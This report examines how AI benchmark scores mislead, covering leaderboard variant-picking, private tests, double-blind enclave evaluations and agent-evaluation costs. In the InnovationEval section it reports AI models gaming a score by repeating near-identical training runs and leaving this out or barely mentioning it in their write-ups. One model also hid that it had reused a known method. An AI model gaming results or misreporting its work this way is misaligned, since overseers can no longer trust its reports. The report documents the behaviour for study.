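Someone can score well above chance on a private test without reading the questions, if they can submit many times and see each score. For example, they could submit 400 sheets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions. Each sheet would get about half right, some a few more and some a few less. They could then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that a sheet with 240 right answers becomes one with 260. Each sheet would now be slightly better than chance, and the majority answer across all 400 would be right on about 76% of the questions.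 On a new test, with no scores to work from, the same method would get about 50%.

Developers of language models are unlikely to do anything so crude, but choosing the best of several versions exploits chance in the same way. Suppose a company has 27 variants of a model, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on 500 private questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest will on average be about 2 standard errors above 70%, so the company can publish a score of about 74% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%.

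| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess with 500 questions | Excess with 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |

The excess grows slowly after the first few variants, and quadrupling the number of questions halves it. The table also assumes that the variants' scores are uncorrelated. In practice, versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores differ less. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is half as large.

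Testers can limit what contestants learn from their scores. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which changes a contestant's displayed score only when a submission beats their previous best by a set margin. An attacker who submitted random answer sheets would see the same score for nearly all of them, and so wouldn't know which ones to reverse.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" in the same year. It compares the result on the developer's own data with the result on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the developer sees only the result on its own data and learns almost nothing new. If they disagree, the developer sees the hidden result with random noise added. The tester allows only a limited number of these disclosures.

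A simpler remedy is to test the chosen model once more on fresh questions, where the luck doesn't carry over. Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, does something similar. Contestants see their scores on one set of data while they work, but Kaggle bases the final ranking on a separate hidden set.

### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between public and private benchmarks on their saturation index, which measures how closely the top models bunch together. A second analysis, which accounted for age, size and other features, found no reliable link between secrecy and saturation either. They reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster and advise against relying on a hidden test set alone.

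Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to firmly reject the idea that hiding the questions helps. Of the 60, 29 were saturated, so four benchmarks picked at random would have about a 6% chance of including none of the saturated ones. Even if all four private benchmarks had escaped saturation, a simple count would not have shown a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, so the comparison could have missed a large benefit.

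Saturation is also a poor proxy for contamination, because top models can score about the same even on questions that none of them has seen. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update the questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99, with its best models scoring around 79%. To find out whether secrecy prevents memorisation, testers would do better to compare one model's scores on published and unpublished questions of equal difficulty.

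### What outsiders lose

A private test can contain as many mistakes as a public one, but fewer people can find them. Outsiders could audit and repair SWE-Bench Pro only because its tasks were public. When models stall at 80% on a private test, outsiders can't tell whether the remaining questions are hard or the answer key is wrong.

They also have to trust the tester's motives. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that sells services to developers might shape a test, perhaps unintentionally, in ways that suit its clients. Scale AI produces training data for developers and also runs the SEAL leaderboards. If its training data and test questions share the same habits and patterns, its clients' models could have an advantage even if no one leaks a question. Similarly, Arena supports itself partly by selling evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks, according to its *FAQ*.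 Neither arrangement proves bias, but bias is harder to rule out when the questions are secret.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a private benchmark of advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the benchmark. Critics then objected that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of it.

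Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch remained free to test any model and publish the results. It admitted that it had not explained its relationship with OpenAI clearly enough to the public or to the benchmark's contributors.

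In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said its contract had limited what it could disclose, but that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI denied having used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

OpenAI's denial covered more than the verbal agreement did. A developer can keep a promise not to train on a set of problems and still use them to choose between versions of a model, or to decide which branch of mathematics needs more work. That would be adaptive overfitting, and searching the training data would not reveal it. Nothing made public in the dispute showed that OpenAI had done either, and it would have had its own reasons to want an accurate measurement. But rival companies had no access to the problems, and a reader comparing their scores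 with o3's had to take OpenAI's word that it had not used them in these ways.

The holdout set was supposed to settle such doubts, since OpenAI would not have its solutions, but Epoch was still preparing it at the time of the dispute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout.

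A more recent benchmark uses unsolved problems, so no developer can buy the answers, though related work in the literature can still help a model. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and had a computer check every proposed proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored 0%.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

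Visitors to Chatbot Arena make up their requests as they go, so the test questions are about as fresh as they can be. The controversy there was about which scores became public. Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model with an 11-point lead should win just under 52%.

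Singh and colleagues combined records of two million contests involving 243 models. They found that some companies had entered many unreleased variants under code names, seen the scores and published only the result they preferred. Meta had 27 variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

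The two sides disagreed most about how much this practice raises a score. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores were spread. For its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena ran a simulation based on real Arena data, with variants of identical quality. It estimated that the best of 50 gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

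A rough calculation supports Arena on the gain that comes from luck. With 3,000 votes between well-matched models, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high. With fewer votes, luck matters more. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped and called the gap ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish whichever score is higher can still get a better rank from noise.

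The problem is harder when the variants really differ, because more votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the highest-scoring one. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena argues that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. But the version that Arena's visitors like most may not be the most useful elsewhere.

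Llama 4 Maverick is an example of how this can mislead people. It rose to second place, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good to them. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the reason may be that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users had.

Arena defended its rules, saying they had been public since March 2024 and were open to every provider, within the limits of its capacity. It said Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It also said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison thought this missed the point, because the unpublished scores would help people judge how good a company is at building useful models. A top score means less when it is the best of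 27 attempts than when the company made only one.

Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena shared its data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Arena complained that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings the paper's total to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories make many of those models.

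Arena changed several rules after the paper appeared. In May 2025 LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that had dropped out of use without an announcement and only 47 that Arena had officially listed as retired.

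By April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the preliminary label to any model with votes from before its release, no matter how many variants the company had tried. A company that wants a score before release must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

These changes deal with most of the luck and with cases like Maverick. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to permanently publish every variant's score and to cap the number a company can test at once, perhaps at three. Arena has done neither. It still lets companies test as many variants as it has room for, and it reports the scores of unreleased models only to the companies that made them.

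## Can a test be both unseen by models and open to checking?

Testers have tried three ways to keep questions hidden from models while still letting others check the results. The first is to publish everything about a test except its questions, but this leaves the answer key unchecked. The second is to run the test inside a machine that hides the questions from the model's owner and the model from the tester. So far, this has meant trusting the company under test with much of the machinery. The third is to keep switching to new questions that cannot have been in any model's training data, but this makes scores hard to compare from year to year.

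### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether a reply matches the key, and the method of combining the marks into one score. The design is the ability the makers want to measure and their evidence that the scores reflect it.

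The SAT already works roughly like this. The College Board, which runs it, keeps questions that are still in use confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict students' grades over four years of college. This evidence is persuasive because the College Board doesn't award the grades. A university can compare SAT scores with its own students' grades without seeing the questions.

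Someone could check a private AI benchmark in the same way. If a hidden coding test ranks models in much the same order as how often maintainers accept their patches, it probably measures something useful. But there are far fewer leading models than students, so the estimate would be rough. Developers also replace their models long before anyone could collect four years of data.

The other precedent is NIST's testing of face recognition software. Any company may send its algorithms to NIST, which runs them all on the same hidden data under the same conditions and often keeps the data secret afterwards. NIST then publishes detailed reports, with analyses of demographic bias and standard measures such as how often an algorithm wrongly matches photos of two different people.

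In these tests, companies send their software to NIST, so they never handle the data, whereas developers of frontier models usually receive the questions. NIST also has no commercial stake in the ranking, which makes its secrecy easier to accept.

Even with a published design, outsiders can't verify that the hidden questions fit the description, that the answer key is right or that nobody saw the questions in advance. A published design for SWE-bench Verified, for example, would not have revealed that one test required a function called `get_annotation`, because the tests are part of the content. Truong and colleagues don't make clear whether scoring is part of the design or the content. They count the scoring rule as content but list scoring criteria among the things testers should disclose.

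Publishing a sample of the questions makes a hidden test slightly easier to check. MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry benchmarks, released 1,200 example prompts for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses more than 24,000. Readers can judge whether the examples are clear and relevant, but not whether they are typical of the hidden prompts.

A cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, can help keep a test unseen but open to checking. Changing one character of the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. A tester who publishes the fingerprint of an answer key before a test, and the key itself afterwards, proves that the answers did not change in between. The tester should add a long random string to any short answer first, because otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprints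 of "true" and "false" and see which one matched.

The hash makes an honest spot check possible, though it doesn't show that the answer key was right. For example, a tester could publish a separate hash for each of 1,000 private questions and its answer, then let a public lottery pick 100 of them to reveal. The tester couldn't swap in better questions, because their hashes wouldn't match. If experts found that 10 of the 100 were broken, they could estimate that between 5% and 17% of the whole set was broken. The 100 revealed questions would no longer be private, and outsiders still wouldn't know whether a developer had seen the rest.

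### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a way to keep test questions hidden from a model's owner without giving the tester the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the pilot the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

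Two outside organisations tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The enclave encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the hardware, so the company that runs the computer can't read what the enclave is processing. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, which lets a remote user check which program will receive their data. The pilot used Intel's memory encryption and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip on Google Cloud.

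Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report from the organisations involved, set out the procedure:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the scoring code.
2. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but it gets no extra access to what is inside.
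3. Each side requests an attestation and checks that the enclave is running the expected software.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the sides can exchange dummy versions of the model and the prompts to work with.
5. Each side uploads its real material and code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed.

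Reviewing the code is difficult because it may contain trade secrets, so the procedure lets each side black out parts of its own code. A program then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, which includes operations such as adding two arrays of numbers but excludes any that could send data over a network. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the hidden code calculates, as long as the code can't leak the prompts.

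PySyft, the software that co-ordinated all this, came from the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's own account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's own staff decrypted and graded the responses to their prompts. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the same idea with public material (the old GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset), so neither risked revealing a secret.

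### What the evaluators had to trust

The pilot did not fully follow the procedure, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The evaluators had to trust four parts of the system:

| Part of the system | Who controlled it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their built-in software | Intel and NVIDIA | If the secret keys leaked, a fake enclave could pass as a real one |
| Code that runs the model | Google | Some was proprietary, so nobody outside could inspect it or check it against the approved list |
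| The enclave's operating system | Google | The source code is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy to compare |
| Service that signs and verifies attestations | Google | It could vouch for the wrong software |

Google controlled three of the four. Enclaves are meant to protect customers from the company that runs the computers, but here that company, Google, also owned the model being tested. AVERI knew that it couldn't inspect some of the code and accepted the arrangement.

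Nothing suggests that Google copied the prompts. A careless engineer could unknowingly break a promise not to keep logs, and the enclave makes this much less likely. It offers weaker protection against a company determined to cheat, at least until outsiders can inspect all the code.

The published steps also don't check that the uploaded weights belong to the model customers use. On Chatbot Arena, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tested differed from the one released to the public. An evaluator could look for such differences by sending the same harmless prompts to the enclave and to the public service.

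Commercial use of enclaves also gives reason for caution. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The campaign revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. The fault may have been in the surrounding software rather than the enclave hardware, but an evaluator's prompts could leak either way.

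Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. They put the computational overhead of an enclave at less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. They do not report the number of prompts, the total cost or any scores.

The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. The pilot's technical report doesn't include how safely the model behaved, though it may be unfair to hold the pilot to that standard because it was a demonstration of a method. Double-blind testing also doesn't make the questions easier for outsiders to check, so someone who doubts the answer key still needs a published design and a spot check.

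### Could the method work for agents?

Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because the security depends on stopping hidden code from sending data out of the enclave, and many agents have to send data out to do their work. If a private task is to find a flaw in a particular program, the agent's first web search will probably include the program's name. If the agent runs on a Google model and searches with Google, the company under test receives that query.

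Tasks that need only files and a command line should work, because those tools can run inside the enclave. The enclave could also hold a saved collection of web pages. The evaluator would have to prepare everything the agent might need, and the test would lose some of the realism of the live web.

The pilot also ran on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of enclaves, which they plan to try next. A long agent task would occupy such a cluster for hours or days, and every change to the scaffold could require another code review.

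They also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test agents with dangerous skills. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. The system they describe doesn't seem to support this. The enclave takes the fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and they warn elsewhere that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the fingerprint was sent. To catch an agent's tampering, the enclave would need to repeat the check during the run, without mistaking the files an agent normally creates for tampering.

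### Questions newer than the model

A tester who uses new questions can publish all of them, because a model trained earlier can't have seen them. LiveCodeBench (2024) collects programming contest problems and records when each was published, so a tester can test a model using only problems published after the model's training data ends.

The dates can also reveal contamination. LiveCodeBench sorted scores by month and found that one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from the website LeetCode that were newer than the model. Harder problems could also cause such a drop, but they should lower other models' scores in the same months too.

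SWE-rebench applies the idea to bug-fixing, with tasks it extracts automatically from recent GitHub projects. Continually adding tasks makes quality harder to control, because experts have to keep reviewing new ones and have less time to do it. A developer can also still train on tasks similar to the new ones.

ForecastBench consists of questions about events that haven't happened yet, such as whether a share price will rise by a certain date. The answers can't leak beforehand because they don't exist when the models make their forecasts. Once the events have happened, anyone can mark the forecasts. This is about as close as a test can get to being both unseen and open to checking, but it measures only forecasting. The results are also slow to arrive, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the answer to a six-month question is known.

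Unsolved research problems avoid the wait if a computer can check the solutions, as in FrontierMath Erdős. But each problem stops being a fair test once its solution is public. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on 68 conjectures, which is about two solutions. Later models can be fairly tested only on the other 66, which are probably harder on average. A better model that solved two of those would also score 3%.

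### Comparing scores on different questions

The same issue affects every test that changes its questions. If one model scores 60% on January's problems and another scores 60% on July's, we can't tell which is better without knowing which set was harder.

Forecasting shows how large this effect can be. A common measure is the Brier score, which counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

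Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster, who always knows the true chance p of an event, would get an average score of:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If every event in a round has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster averages 0.25. In another round, where every event has a 95% chance, someone who always answers 80% averages 0.07. The second forecaster appears far better than the perfect one because the second round was easier.

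Comparing an older model with a newer one also leaves the tester with fewer usable questions, because the questions must be new to both. Suppose a contest benchmark gains 40 problems a month, and a tester compares two models at the end of August. One model's training data ends in January and the other's in June. The tester could use the 280 problems from February through August to test the older model alone, but only the 80 from July and August to compare the two. For scores near 50%, using 80 problems instead of 280 raises the standard error from 3.0 percentage points to 5.6.

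Anchor items, questions that appear in more than one version of a test, make scores from different versions partly comparable again. Suppose model A scores 60% on January's test and model B scores 60% on July's, and both tests include the same 100 secret anchor questions. If A gets 50% of the anchors right and B gets 65%, B is probably the better model and July's other questions were probably harder. The standard error of that 15-point gap could be as high as 7 points, so a tester would want more anchors before drawing a firm conclusion.

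The anchors also have to stay secret between the two tests, although new questions were meant to avoid the need for secrecy. If B had seen some of the anchors and gained 10 points on them from memory, the tester would overestimate the difficulty of July's new questions by about 10 points. B would then get too much credit for the whole test, even though it had never seen the new questions.

An old model can serve as an anchor instead. The tester also runs model A on July's problems, which are new to it too, so any change in its score comes from a difference in difficulty and from chance. Open-weight models are more dependable for this because the tester can store them, whereas developers eventually withdraw old models from their servers. The method works less well for forecasting, because an old model knows less and less about current events, which would make each new round look harder than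 it is.

### A test that expired within nine months

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) shows how quickly a test question can stop being new to models. It describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI. The target was to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO in January 2026, too late for the first two models in the study to have seen it. Outsiders could still read the SDPO paper and judge whether the comparison was fair.

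Each model had 3,000 GPU hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but its method also slowed training, and the figure was 15% for the same training time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, as a company can by testing many variants on a leaderboard. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch excluded these gains, but had to check the models' work closely to find them.

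Before Epoch finished its write-up, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score in the study by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO" while working. Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memorisation, but anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that AI had become better at inventing training methods.

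InnovationEval still works for models whose training data is older than the paper. For newer models, it tests whether they can carry out a technique they already know, which also proved difficult. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several experiments failed. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

Epoch will need a more recent paper to test invention in newer models, and 15% of the gain from that paper's method may be easier or harder to achieve than 15% of SDPO's. Epoch could find out by running Sol on the new problem, but each attempt uses thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

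## What does a repeatable result from an agent cost?

Epoch AI's test of invention is expensive partly because each attempt involves training models. Ordinary agent benchmarks can also cost hundreds or thousands of dollars for a full pass, which is one run at every task, and a second pass may give a score several points higher or lower. A repeatable result needs many runs, and its price is roughly:

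Cost = tasks × runs per task × (tokens + computing time + grading)

### Where the money goes

The biggest charge is usually for tokens, and it grows faster than the number of steps because the model processes the whole conversation again at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,000 more. The model processes about 2 million input tokens over 40 steps and about 7 million over 80. At September 2025 prices, the input for the 40-step run would have cost about $30 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ($15 per million tokens) and about 20 cents with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ($0.10 per million).

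The scaffold affects the length of the instructions and the number of steps. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, with a much leaner one on the same models and tasks. Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text and took 2 to 7 times as many steps. The success rates were similar, but each success cost 5 to 30 times as much with Claude Code.

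Providers also charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) compared two scaffolds, pi and Claude Code, on the same job with the same model. At list prices, a run cost $0.08 through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the provider served more of pi's input from its cache.

The most detailed public accounts are in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the leaderboard whose runs cost about $40,000 in all. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used the leaderboard's records to work out what a full pass cost for each agent:

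| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Median pass | Dearest pass | Range per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing bugs | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $0.08–32.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research results | 45 | $66 | $510 | $0.05–11.33 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.05–17.14 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.02–5.37 |
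| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 | $0.00–9.62 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.01–3.61 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.00–0.90 |

The medians add up to $790 and the highest bills to $7,630. Neither total includes Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, which Kapoor and colleagues never ran because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

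Dollar figures like these date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after releasing it, so the same run could cost a fifth as much a few months later. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) logs how much each agent uses its model, so costs can be compared across time.

Computing time adds most to the cost when the agent has to train models itself. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics chip for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. According to Hugging Face, the chips account for about $2,700 of the $5,500 cost of one pass. Grading can also be expensive. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate 20 research papers, the agent costs about $8,000 and the model judge another $1,320.

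### Higher bills and lower scores

Spending more on an agent often doesn't raise its score. On eight of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, a cheaper agent scored at least as high as the most expensive one. On Online Mind2Web, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577, while one built on GPT-5 scored 42% for $171. On GAIA, Hugging Face found that one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

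Kapoor and colleagues also compared models at lower and higher reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave an equal or lower score. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pass through a small benchmark, so luck probably explains some of the drops. Still, if extra reasoning reliably produced large gains, more of the comparisons would probably show them.

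### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shorten

Using fewer tasks saves money and works very well for benchmarks of single questions. HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Hugging Face cites later research that cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another project cut MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%.

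These tests could shrink so much because many of their questions were redundant. If the same models get two questions right, the second adds little to the ranking. A question that every model gets right adds nothing.

Agent benchmarks have much less redundancy. They usually start with dozens or hundreds of tasks, and success on one task poorly predicts success on another. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between pairs of tasks, measured across agents, ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench. The tasks may need different skills, or chance may have a large effect on each result. Either way, removing a task loses information that the others don't replace.

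Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved, because results on these tasks should reveal the most about an agent's ability. The formula p(1 − p) measures how much a result reveals when the agent's chance of success is p. It gives 0.25 when that chance is 50% but only 0.09 when it is 90%. To test the method, Ndzomga chose tasks using some agents' results and then checked whether scores on those tasks ranked other agents correctly.

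The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a benchmark about 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller (Hugging Face says 2 to 3.5 times). Even in the hardest check, where the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, a short test could put about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full one. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less accurate. A company could therefore use the short test to choose between two agents, but not to estimate how often an agent will fail.

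The method also depends on having enough medium-difficulty tasks, and SciCode had only four. The tasks must be reselected as agents improve, since a task that half of them solve this year may be trivial next year. The full benchmark's ranking often came from single runs, so some of the order that the short test preserved may have been due to chance.

Tests that involve training a model can hardly be shortened. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, tests a new model design by training it on 16 datasets. The standard procedure tries five training settings on each dataset, for 12 hours per setting, which takes 960 hours on an advanced graphics chip and costs about $2,400. Testing the trained models on fewer examples would save almost nothing. Leaving out datasets would save money, but the test would cover less physics.

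### How much a score varies

A score can change because the tester picked different tasks or because the agent had better luck on the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For n tasks with r runs each, the standard error is:

SE = √[ (B + W/r) / n ]

Here B is the variance between tasks, which is large when an agent finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. W is the average variance between runs of the same task. When each task is run once and scored pass or fail, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate.

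An agent that solves 60% of 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so its success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 46% to 74%.

Rerunning the same 50 tasks reduces only the W part. In an example from Miller, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks, which makes B equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. The table uses those values and a price of $3.26 per run, the median for SWE-bench Verified Mini.

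| Tasks and runs | Price | Standard error on the same tasks | Standard error for new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | $163 | 5.8 points | 7.1 points |
| 50 tasks, 4 runs each | $652 | 2.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | $652 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 50 tasks, 8 runs each | $1,304 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | $1,304 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

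Repeatability in the narrow sense, getting the same score again on the same tasks, depends only on the total number of runs. But most readers care about how an agent would perform on new tasks, and running 400 tasks once is much more informative about that than running 50 tasks eight times. Even unlimited reruns of the 50 tasks would leave an error of 4.1 points. Testers often repeat tasks anyway because good new ones take a long time to write.

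The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. All of SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 projects, and an agent that is good with Django code will probably do well on many of the Django tasks. Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) directly measured how much scores vary by chance. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two settings, with ten full passes through SWE-bench Verified for each combination, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, close to the 1.8 expected for 500 tasks based on Miller's example.

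Half of those runs used a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model always choose its most likely next token. Tiny differences in the computers' arithmetic can still change which token it chooses. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. One run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

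Lowering the temperature may also change the ability being measured. In one scaffold, a model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, and its results varied just as much between passes.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose one agent solves 60% of tasks and another solves 55%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when no gap exists. If each agent gets its own random sample, the number of tasks needed per agent is about:

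n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / gap² = 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,500

At $3.26 a run, that comes to nearly $10,000 to detect a difference that companies routinely advertise.

Comparing two agents takes far fewer tasks if both get the same ones, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the gap. Suppose the agents take the same 500 tasks and get different results on 65. Of those 65, the first agent solves 45 and the second solves the other 20, so the gap is 25 tasks, or 5 percentage points. The standard error is about √65 / 500, or 1.6 points. With separate samples of 500 tasks it would be 3.1 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

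If the agents get different results on 13% of tasks, as in this example, about 400 shared tasks are enough to meet the tester's target. If they differ on 25%, the tester needs about 780. Pairing helps most when the agents are similar, which is also when the gap between them is likely to be small.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used paired comparisons to measure how much the scaffold matters for fixing bugs. They ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of the results, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Without the reruns, they could easily have mistaken this random variation for an effect of the scaffold.

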